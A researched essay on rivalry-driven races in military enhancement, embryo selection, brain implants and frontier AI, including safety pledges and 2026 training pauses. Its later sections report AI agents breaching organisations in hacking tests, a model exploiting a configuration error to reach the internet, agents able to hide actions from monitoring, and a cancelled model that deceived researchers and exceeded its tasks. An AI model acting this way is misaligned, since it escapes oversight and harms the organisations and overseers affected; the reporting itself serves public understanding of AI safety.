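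Export controls are more closely connected to enhancement. In December 2021 the Commerce Department restricted American exports to the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes. It said they supported the Chinese military, including through "purported brain-control weaponry". The phrase resembles He Fuchu's forecast, though the department did not publish evidence of a working weapon. In January 2025 it began to require licences for exports of some laboratory instruments, including advanced flow cytometers, which measure individual cells. It listed human enhancement and brain-machine interfaces among the military uses it feared. A belief about what a rival might do with biology clearly contributed to this rule. The rule also affects civilian research, since cancer researchers use the same instruments.

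Congress has not finished the next defence policy law. *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* (Defense Daily) reports that the House passed its version in July 2026 by 216 to 212. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that version with the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. If the outgoing Congress does not agree on a text before January, the new one will have to start again.

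Rivalry influences the defence budget as a whole. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators recommend about $1.07 trillion and cite "increasingly aligned adversaries", with China listed first. They add almost $92 billion for critical areas to the president's discretionary request. The areas they name include munitions, drones, air and missile defence, and shipbuilding, but not human enhancement. The list is not exhaustive, but it suggests that most of the spending driven by fear of China goes to areas like these. Even the commission's full request, at $3 billion a year, would equal about 0.3% of the recommended total.

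US spending on enhancement is hard to estimate because the work is spread across medical research, DARPA and the separate services, and because the total depends on what counts. The air force's headphone project with Neurable costs roughly a millionth of the 2027 budget. In 2021 the army announced a contract with Microsoft for augmented-reality headsets that could be worth up to about $22 billion over ten years. The headsets fit the broad definition of enhancement because they help healthy soldiers see and aim, but soldiers can take them off, and some early users complained of headaches and nausea. Choosing one project or the other as an example could support opposite conclusions about whether America was racing.

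### How Chinese writers read American research

Chinese officers were making similar arguments about the United States long before the commission's report. In the 2017 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, they wrote that developed countries, above all the United States, had taken steps to occupy the "commanding heights" of military conflict in biology. They urged the PLA to seize those heights and recalled "two bombs, one satellite", the Cold War effort in which China built nuclear weapons and a satellite under pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union. Wortzel reads this as a call to match foreign advances in AI and genetics.

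Chinese spending on brain research is firmer evidence that one side's programme prompts another's. Kania reports that China started its Brain Project, planned for 2016 to 2030, in response to the American brain research programme that President Obama announced in 2013. The Chinese project may eventually receive billions in funding. It mostly concerns brain disease, cognition and brain-inspired computing, but the Central Military Commission appears to have started a military project alongside it. Kania adds that the PLA took an anxious interest when DARPA opened an office for biological technologies in 2014.

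Some of the Chinese accusations closely resemble Ratcliffe's. According to Wortzel, Communist Party periodicals have claimed that the United States may already be working on enhancing human abilities. Others are stranger. Du Chao claimed that American scientists at Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland, were developing a genetically modified bedbug. Zhang Shibo alleged that Monsanto and DuPont were isolating the genes of different ethnic groups, which he thought might lead to genetic weapons.

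History makes such suspicions easier to believe in China than they might be elsewhere. During the Japanese occupation, the Japanese military's Unit 731 tested diseases on Chinese people. In 1946 the American government gave the unit's leader, Shiro Ishii, immunity in exchange for his data, and the United States kept its own biological weapons programme until 1969. Chinese propaganda still emphasises this history. None of it shows that America has such a programme today, but a Chinese officer could find it as persuasive as the commissioners found the case of He Jiankui.

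China and the United States also face a security dilemma. Each can honestly describe its measures as protection, but the other treats them as a reason to take more of its own. Wortzel counts 25 or 26 Chinese brigades trained to defend against chemical, biological and similar attacks, and thinks they reflect a genuine fear of attack. The US Army has two on active service, and his first recommendation is to add more. He also warns that Chinese doctrine mixes attack with defence, so even defensive research could serve an offensive purpose. Policy on genetic data follows the same pattern. China opened a national gene bank in 2016, by some accounts partly because laboratories abroad were storing Chinese genetic information. In 2025 Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act, partly to keep American genetic information out of foreign hands.

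Wortzel's method can also worsen the dilemma. In his experience, Chinese officials who praise a powerful foreign military are implicitly calling on the PLA to develop the same capability. He studied the PLA for decades, so his judgement deserves weight. But under this rule, a Chinese essay admiring American research counts as evidence of Chinese intentions, and a Chinese reader could just as easily apply the rule to American reports about China.

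There is less evidence from Russia. Davis and colleagues report Russian work on brain stimulation, stress and a brain-interface chip, and quote Russian military scientists who foresee soldiers "controlling combat equipment through neural signals". In that forecast, the scientists don't give an American programme as the reason for building such soldiers. Davis and colleagues think Russia lags behind both China and the United States and has little money for breakthroughs. Russian commanders may be more willing to use stimulants, however, if they believe the drugs will help tired troops keep fighting in Ukraine.

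### MKULTRA

The United States once ran a secret programme partly because it misjudged what communist states could do to the human mind. In 1949 Cardinal József Mindszenty confessed to improbable crimes at a show trial in Hungary, and CIA officials suspected drugs or hypnosis. The next year the agency began Project Bluebird to study interrogation and behaviour control. During the Korean War, captured American airmen confessed to dropping germ bombs, a claim historians have since discredited. Another 21 American prisoners chose not to go home. The American journalist Edward Hunter had introduced the public to the word "brainwashing", which seemed to describe what was happening.

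In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, gave a speech about Soviet "brain warfare". Three days later he approved MKULTRA, a programme under which the agency paid for experiments with LSD, hypnosis and electric shocks. Some 80 institutions took part, including universities, hospitals and prisons. Some subjects did not know they were part of an experiment. In November 1953 a CIA chemist secretly gave LSD to Frank Olson, an army scientist, who fell to his death from a New York hotel window nine days later.

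In 1956 two doctors, Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, reported in a study for the CIA that communist interrogators relied on isolation, exhaustion and relentless questioning, not on the secret drug or device that had been feared. The agency's MKULTRA programme nevertheless continued into the 1960s. It already had its own staff and money, and fear of communist methods was only part of the reason for it, since the CIA also wanted drugs for its own interrogations and covert operations.

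MKULTRA shows the dangers of secrecy as well as of rivalry. In 1973 the CIA's director, Richard Helms, ordered most of the files destroyed, and the public learned of the experiments only in the mid-1970s. Consent rules for American research are much stricter today, but they protect soldiers less well if a programme is secret. A claim about a rival that outsiders cannot check is a convenient reason for keeping a programme secret.

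### Which signs of a race are visible

The first of the three signs of a race is the easiest to find. The China Brain Project, the American export controls and the law against Chinese suppliers were all, at least in part, responses to what a rival was doing or might do. The China Brain Project is the best example because it involved new research money. The American measures are mostly attempts to slow China down, which can be done without speeding up anyone's enhancement research.

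There is little sign that either country has developed an enhancement sooner because of the other. The PLA's brain-interface team had been working for many years before the recent alarm. The weak electrical stimulation that Chinese military doctors recommend for tired pilots and the American headphones are both modest technologies with civilian uses, and someone might well have developed them without any rivalry. Stronger evidence would be an enhancement budget that rose soon after news about the other side, or a trial that officials shortened because of such news.

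The evidence that rivalry weakens safeguards is mixed. The commission cited the race with China in urging Congress to simplify regulation and exempt familiar biotechnology products from unnecessary rules, but this would loosen controls chiefly on commercial products. For soldiers, it recommended new ethical principles, and Davis and colleagues want bans. Kania attributes China's early lead in CRISPR trials partly to lighter regulation, but those rules were light to begin with, so they are not evidence that officials relaxed them to keep up with America.

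The lack of a visible programme is also weaker evidence here that none exists than it would be for warships, which satellites can photograph. Experiments on a few dozen volunteers would fit in an ordinary clinic, and MKULTRA ran for years in dozens of institutions without the public noticing.

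## Competition among companies and parents for cognitive enhancement

Enhancement could spread even if no army wanted it. Parents want their children to compete well with other children, and companies can make money by helping them. So far, companies sell services that help parents choose between embryos, and a few others hope to edit embryos. Makers of brain implants are testing them on paralysed patients, but some of their backers hope to eventually sell the implants to healthy people.

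### When every parent buys the same advantage

Suppose a school admits the top 10% of children in an exam scored like an IQ test, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 (about two-thirds of children score within 15 points of the average). If one couple added 7 points to their child's expected score, the child's chance of a place would rise from 10% to about 21%. If every couple did the same, the pass mark would rise by 7 points and each child's chance would return to 10%. A child whose parents then refused would have a 4% chance. Every couple therefore has a reason to pay for the enhancement, even though no child's chance of a place improves if they all do.

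The "genetic supermarket" is a proposed system in which parents choose their children's genes with little interference from the state. In *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket*, Gyngell and Douglas (2014) argue that choices which are rational for each family could harm society as a whole, including later generations. Height is one of their examples. A tall child has an advantage only while other children are shorter, and a population 5 centimetres taller would need more food and longer beds.

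The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, describes an "enhanced rat race" in which each group of enhanced children risks losing out to the next, better-enhanced group. A woman with the best genes available in 2040 might find at 22 that employers preferred people born in 2045. Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's child*, applies the argument to gene editing, where people cannot simply upgrade their genes the way they can replace an outdated phone.

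Sparrow's argument about obsolescence depends on how fast the technology improves. *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, in Bioethics Today, calls rapid progress in gene editing an empirical speculation, but acknowledges that Sparrow avoids claiming it is likely. *Could Genetic Enhancement Really Lead to Obsolescence?* (Zuk, Kostick and Lázaro-Muñoz, 2019) also questions his conclusion. Sparrow replies that safe editing for enhancement is still far beyond current abilities, so anyone who thinks the subject worth debating must already expect rapid progress. That is a fair point against enthusiasts, but a technology can improve quickly until it works and then level off. For example, doctors still use measles vaccines based on strains from the 1960s.

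The school example leaves out a benefit described by the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly and the economist Garett Jones, who argue that intelligence has network effects, meaning that one person's ability also helps other people. More able groups seem to cooperate better on shared problems, which builds trust and prosperity. If Anomaly and Jones are right, enhancement would not get more children into the school, but it might give the town better doctors and a better-run council. However, groups and countries with higher test scores also tend to have better schools and healthier children, so it is hard to tell how much ability itself contributes. Anomaly also has a commercial interest, since he works with Herasight, a company that scores embryos.

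Intelligence probably brings both positional and non-positional benefits. Parents competing for school places care about the positional ones, and a government that wants economic growth should care about the others. In Singapore the positional part may be large. *Human Genetic Enhancement and Eugenics in Singapore* invokes the "Red Queen" principle, named after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. Enhanced children would have to work harder and harder to keep up with enhanced classmates, in a country where good qualifications no longer guarantee a career.

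### How much ten embryos could add

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and transfer one or more of the embryos to the womb. Since parents often have more embryos than they need, someone has to choose. A company can read the DNA in a few cells of each embryo and work out a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with a trait. The expected gain from implanting the embryo with the highest score, compared with an average one, is:

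gain = m × s × r

Here m is the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The standard deviation among siblings, s, is about 10.6 IQ points. It is smaller than the population's 15 points because only about half of the genetic variation lies within families, and 15/√2 = 10.6. The accuracy of the score, r, is its correlation with the trait, so r² is the share of the trait's variation that the score accounts for.

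In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) made an early estimate of what selection could achieve with full knowledge of the relevant genes, when nobody yet had a useful score for intelligence. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they assumed a genetic spread of 7.5 points among siblings and simulated 10 million couples. Choosing the best of ten embryos gave an average gain of 11.5 points. The formula gives the same answer if genes explain half of the variation, since r is then 0.71 and 1.54 × 10.6 × 0.71 is about 11.5.

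Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used the polygenic scores available at the time. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men as if they were couples, and simulated ten children for each of 500 pairs. Their score explained only 4.3% of the variation in IQ, so r was about 0.21. For ten embryos, the formula gives a gain of 3.4 points, and their simulation gave about 3. For the five embryos that a typical IVF cycle produces, the gain was about 2.5 points.

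The newest company claim is more than twice as large. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that Nucleus Genomics, an American start-up, launched a set of models called Vitruvian in September 2026. Nucleus advertised "14 IQ points", which is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who did not use the score would not deliberately choose the worst embryo, so the useful comparison is with an average one. The company claims a gain over the average of about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

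Independent estimates of the ceiling vary. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis by the writer Gwern Branwen, puts it at 9 points for the best of ten, on the basis that common genetic variants explain at least a third of the variation. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* takes a figure of 14% from a study of siblings and calculates a ceiling of about 6 points. These estimates fit the same formula:

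| Source | Variation explained by the score | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom (perfect score) | 50% | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (ceiling) | 33% | 9 points |
| Nucleus (company claim) | 19% | 7 points |
| The Infinitesimal (ceiling) | 14% | 6 points |
| Karavani and colleagues (2019 score) | 4.3% | 3 points |

Nucleus therefore claims a larger gain than the maximum estimated in The Infinitesimal, probably in part because of a statistical adjustment. The company tested its score on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, using a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. Short tests measure ability imprecisely, so Nucleus adjusted its result upwards to estimate the score's link with underlying ability. If the test had a reliability of 0.6, for example, a score that explained 11% of the differences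 in test results would explain about 18% of the differences in underlying ability. The 14% ceiling would also rise after the same adjustment if the tests behind it were imprecise.

The adjustment is reasonable in principle, because parents care about ability, not luck on the day of the test. But it assumes that everything the test measures reliably is intelligence, and the people tested were all of European ancestry. Karavani and colleagues forecast in 2019 that a score explaining four times as much variation would double the gain to about 6 points, so a gain of 7 would not be surprising if Nucleus's score is as good as the company claims. Outside researchers need to test the score to find out whether it is.

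### What parents would actually get

An average gain does not guarantee a gain for any one child. Karavani and colleagues considered a score that explained 15% of the variation in IQ, much more than theirs did, and combined it with information about the parents. Choosing the best of ten embryos raised the expected IQ from 100 to about 106. Still, 95% of such children would have IQs between 88 and 125, and about a quarter would be below average. The same researchers studied 28 large families with grown children. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* reports that the child with the top score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of these families.

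Some embryo transfers also fail. If each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth and a couple with five embryos tries them in order of score, the child will sometimes come from the second or third embryo, and the expected gain falls by about 43%. That would reduce Nucleus's claimed gain of about 5 points to about 3. Older women usually produce fewer embryos, which reduces the gain further.

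Choosing for several traits at once has a similar effect. If parents gave equal weight to four unrelated traits, they would get about half as much gain in each as if they had chosen for that trait alone. Parents who chose only for IQ might also unknowingly raise their child's risks of anorexia and autism, which Carmi Lab notes are correlated with a genetic tendency towards higher IQ.

Choosing among more embryos brings diminishing gains. The Infinitesimal calculates that choosing among ten embryos for educational attainment adds about ten months of schooling, and that choosing among 1,000 would add another ten months. Repeated selection could do much more. Shulman and Bostrom describe a method in which scientists select embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, cross them, and repeat the process, with each round taking perhaps six months. The resulting child would be less closely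 related to the parents, which might put many people off, and nobody has had a baby this way.

This limit weakens Sparrow's argument, at least for selection. Even if Nucleus is right, the gain from selecting among five embryos has risen by only about 3 points since 2019. That hardly makes a child selected in 2019 obsolete beside one selected in 2026, since The Infinitesimal points out that the same person's score changes by an average of 8 points between two tests taken a month apart. Sparrow's rat race would need editing or repeated selection, because the gain from a single round of choosing among ten embryos soon approaches its ceiling.

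### Companies that sell embryo scores

Live Science (2026) names four companies that offer polygenic embryo selection: Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus. Orchid has concentrated on diseases, while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, according to *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026). Nucleus told CBS News that it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits that include intelligence (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*).

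Nucleus raised $14 million in January 2025, bringing its total to about $32 million. Its backers include Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, and the former Coinbase executive Balaji Srinivasan. In autumn 2025 it advertised in the New York subway with the slogan "Have Your Best Baby". It also put up banners stating that IQ is 50% genetic, without explaining that its own score captures far less than that.

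A week before the Vitruvian launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify which embryo would be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, had already concluded that polygenic screening was unproven and that clinics should not yet use it. *Foretelling the Future*, a review of embryo testing, also calls polygenic screening experimental, because most of the data come from modelling and not from children.

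A couple who choose an embryo today will not know the adult's IQ until the 2040s, and they will never learn how the other embryos would have turned out. A company that claims a larger gain can therefore win customers from a more careful rival. Competition could weaken companies' caution in this way, but the public record doesn't show that Nucleus released its score sooner, or made bolder claims, because of Herasight or Orchid. It might have done the same without competitors, because claims of large gains also attract investors.

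This competition does not require a rival country. In his launch announcement, Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, compared people with AI rather than Americans with the Chinese: "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too."

### Companies that want to edit embryos

Editing could in principle go beyond the best embryo that a couple produces. It is also much harder and riskier, because scientists would have to change many variants to make a useful difference to intelligence, without damaging anything else. In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Anomaly said that editing many genes at once may be "quite a few years away", and that embryo selection will be the main practical method until then. He has an interest in saying so, but the technical obstacles are real.

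Investors have nevertheless started to fund research. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a San Francisco company, had raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, which the entrepreneur Cathy Tie started that year, both say their goal is to prevent inherited disease. Preventive has said it will not try to create a baby unless research shows that editing is safe.

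Congress prevents American regulators from considering trials of edited embryos, and many other countries have bans or moratoria. The Journal reported that Preventive had looked at places with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates. Competition between countries could matter even if no government seeks smarter citizens, because a company needs only one willing host. A small state might accept the work to attract clinics and investment, and other countries might then loosen their rules to keep theirs from leaving. So far this is only a possibility, and the companies defend their work in public by citing sick children more than foreign rivals.

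### Brain-computer interfaces as an industry

Governments show more interest in brain-computer interfaces, and at least one, China's, is explicitly seeking national advantage in them. In the summer of 2025 seven Chinese government bodies published a plan for the industry that aims for breakthroughs in key technologies by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030. It covers implants and wearable devices for use in medicine, industry and consumer products. Earlier that year China's health insurance authority had created standard billing categories for fitting and removing the implants, so that hospitals could charge for these procedures.

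The American industry relies more on private investors. Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025. Synchron, whose implant reaches the brain through a blood vessel without opening the skull, raised $200 million that November. Early in 2026 Merge Labs, co-founded by Altman, announced about $250 million in funding, some of it from OpenAI, to work on less invasive ways of connecting brains to computers. Unlike most of its competitors, which talk first about patients, Merge talks openly about linking human and artificial intelligence.

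Very few people have the implants. Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Synchron had treated about ten. In China, the developers of the Beinao-1 implant had fitted it to three patients by March 2025 and planned to treat ten more that year. Precision Neuroscience, another American firm, received clearance in April 2025 to sell a thin film of electrodes for use of up to 30 days. At the start of 2026, no American company had permission to sell a permanent implant that lets a paralysed person control a computer.

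The trials treat patients, so they provide little evidence about enhancement. China has reasons to want exports and better care for people with strokes, which could explain why it promotes the industry. But the goal of globally influential companies implies a comparison with foreign ones, and the deadlines may encourage officials to judge progress by the number of implants. Hospitals hurrying to reach a target number of patients would be a sign of weakening safeguards, but high numbers alone would not be, since they could also come from a long queue of patients who want the treatment.

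Companies that develop brain implants for patients may also fail to sell them to healthy people, because a healthy office worker has as little reason as a healthy soldier to accept brain surgery. Wearable devices don't require surgery, but employers might buy them to detect tired workers long before employees buy them to think faster.

### Twenty years before a selected child starts work

National advantage is harder to find as a motive for embryo selection. Singapore comes closest, because its government worries about having too few people. Chin, Lim and Muhsin (2024), in *Polygenic testing for IVF embryo selection in Singapore*, report that the fertility rate fell to 0.97 children per woman in 2023, which threatens economic growth and the supply of conscripts. The government responds with generous IVF subsidies, but their purpose is to increase births, and Chin and colleagues advise caution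 about adding polygenic tests.

A fictional scenario in Quartz describes how pressure might build on a government that bans enhancement. Talented people leave to get it abroad, parents hear about cleverer children in other countries, and the armed forces start to worry. The scenario's weakest point is that events move too fast, since a government would have a long time to respond before a rival's selected babies grew up.

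Suppose that from 2027 one birth in ten in some country followed selection worth 5 IQ points. The average of each new year-group would rise by half a point. The first of these children would start work in about 2047. If people work for 45 years, the average of the whole workforce would rise by only about 0.01 points a year from then on. The total gain by 2060 would be about 0.15 points, far too little for a rival to notice.

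The effect on the number of exceptionally able people would be larger. If a group of children had an average IQ of 105 instead of 100, nearly three times as many would score above 145. Even if this applied to one birth in ten, each year-group would have about 18% more such people. This is the best economic argument for a national programme, because a small number of scientists and founders may account for much of a country's innovation. But a high score doesn't make someone an inventor, and the calculation assumes that selection works as well at the extremes as it does on average. A government that wanted more exceptional scientists by 2030 would do better to admit them from abroad.

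## Competition to build more capable artificial minds

AI moves much faster than embryo selection because a company can sell a new model as soon as it finishes testing it. AI companies also announce their budgets, releases and some of their pauses, so outsiders can look for signs of a race more easily in AI than in drugs or gene editing.

### Who claims to be racing

In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a "global AI competition" that policy decisions would settle. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes both in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work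 at least as well as the most capable people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

These statements are weak evidence of the companies' motives. OpenAI and Google were answering a government request for advice on AI policy, and a company that wants government help or lighter rules would mention China whether or not Chinese models affected its plans.

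How companies treat one another is better evidence. American newspapers reported that in December 2025, after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and put off work on advertising and other products to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later. Its main rival is now Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. The timing may be a coincidence, but OpenAI itself compared the two companies' models, saying that Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

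### Which motive pays

Money is harder to fake than a statement. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compared what four American companies said they would spend in 2026 on buildings, chips and other lasting equipment, as they revised their plans during the year:

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
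| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

All four companies raised their plans in the same half-year, which could be because each was watching the others or because all of them had more customers than they could serve. Microsoft made the only cut in the table because capacity it was buying from other companies would arrive late, which had nothing to do with rivals.

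The companies have kept spending despite their investors' doubts. According to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), these four and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on equipment and buildings in the first nine months of 2026. That was more than the $542.9 billion their businesses generated, which had not happened since 2011. They cut share buybacks by 83% to help pay for it. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, and 52% expected at least one big AI spender to announce a cut within six months.

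A firm that spends more than its income despite its shareholders' objections may well be afraid of falling behind, but it may also see strong demand from customers. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a survey of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, in which 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned a cut. Fear of rivals and hope of sales probably both matter, but company accounts don't show how much each contributes to the spending.

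The Pentagon has asked for far less, and Congress may give it less still. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported in April that the request included $54.6 billion for a small office that tests autonomous systems, up from $225.9 million the year before. By October the figure for drones was $53.6 billion. According to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026), only $4.5 billion of that would go to "collaborative autonomy", roughly the software that lets machines work together, and most of the rest would pay for drones, drone defences and supply lines. The administration also wants $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

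Together these two requests come to about $100 billion, and the four companies' plans are about seven times as large. Congress has not approved the money, which the administration put in a separate $350 billion package. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the House has proposed only $60 billion for that package, mostly for munitions and current conflicts. The Senate committee's regular defence bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone work. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said in October that he was seeking roughly $50 billion for autonomous systems, but reporters disagree on whether this is the same money as the $53.6 billion.

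The comparison is rough. Amazon's total includes warehouses, the companies' data centres also run ordinary websites, and secret military budgets are left out. China publishes no comparable figure for military AI. But these errors would have to be enormous to reverse the result. In the United States, companies seeking sales pay for most of the progress towards more capable artificial minds, while the armed forces mainly buy machines that can use them.

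### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

Nobody can observe how capable AI would be in 2026 if one company had built it without competitors. Some of the speed of progress would probably have come anyway. Rendall and colleagues' *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that programmers already use AI to build AI, so each good model helps produce the next. A lone company would do that too, because it saves labour.

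Companies that tried to slow their research might also slow it less than expected. In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of its chips used for research finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18, because its stock of chips keeps growing. The model takes the growth of computing power as given, but the spending plans above suggest that rivalry may affect it. If fear of Google leads Microsoft to build data centres sooner, competition speeds up AI by increasing the supply of chips, whatever share of them goes to research.

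Release dates are easier to link to rivals, but they are a poor measure of progress because a company can release models more often by making each improvement smaller. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI as releasing models at "breakneck speed". OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two companion models, Sol and Luna, later that month, and it planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. The code red of December 2025 shows that a rival can make a company hurry to finish and sell a model, but not how many months earlier the underlying ability arrived.

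### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

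Anthropic's stated reason was that a pause by one careful developer could leave the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research at the frontier. The argument matches the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead. Gan's calculations, in which one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, also give it some support.

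This is the clearest example of the third sign of a race, because the company cited its rivals' behaviour as the reason for weakening a written safeguard. The practical effect is less clear, since Anthropic had never publicly invoked its pledge to halt development and the new version added regular reports on risk. But a pledge that no longer applies when rivals are close will not restrain a company when competition is strongest. In its April 2025 safety framework, OpenAI similarly said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every company reserves that right, one careless release can lead them all to lower their standards.

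Politicians have tried to loosen rules too. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Its supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. At an army conference in October 2026, Hegseth told officials, "I want you to tell me which rules can be signed away," referring to rules that slow the adoption of new technology. Some of those rules only protect established contractors from competition and could be removed without endangering anyone, but others may require testing.

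### Pauses and a cancelled model

The same companies slowed down several times in 2026, which would be unexpected if they were simply racing. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI announced a two-week halt to one kind of training and a longer hold on its largest planned run.

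Anthropic also disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said that it had stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated workplaces in which a model learns by trial and error.

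OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company had teams of agents try to escape its restricted systems, and they found software flaws that nobody had known were dangerous, including one in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access cut off. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

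*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

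OpenAI also cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said more mildly that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". The company released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after scrapping the earlier model.

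OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, which a company that cared only about speed would have shipped. It did not need to be altruistic to do so, since businesses won't pay for an assistant that opens their applications without permission. Competition may reward caution about faults that customers can see, but the danger lies in faults that they can't see or that hurt someone else.

The two training pauses covered different kinds of work and lasted 25 days in total, far less than the 51 extra months of a common rule in Gan's scenario. Both followed accidents and ended once the company had strengthened its controls. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The pauses are good evidence that a leading lab can stop for a few weeks without losing its position, but they provide little evidence about whether it could stop for a year.

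### Attempts to slow down together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in a 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that outside evaluators work inside the companies, the industry coordinate its pace, and governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's precaution of admitting evaluators, whereas players in the race experiment copied each other's risky moves.

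The second step would slow development the most, but is also the hardest. Amodei acknowledged the industry's usual objection that a lab may lose its commercial lead if it slows its research. Companies that agree to limit what they produce may also break competition law, so they would probably need the government's permission. President Trump was unenthusiastic. Two days after the essay, The New York Times reported that he thought a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI.

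On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). The signatories promised four layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties. A company can move faster than its rivals without breaking the accord, though the audits could catch a dangerous model before release.

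The American and Chinese governments have also started to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on 26 September that the first meeting would take place by November. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the two sides would set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026).

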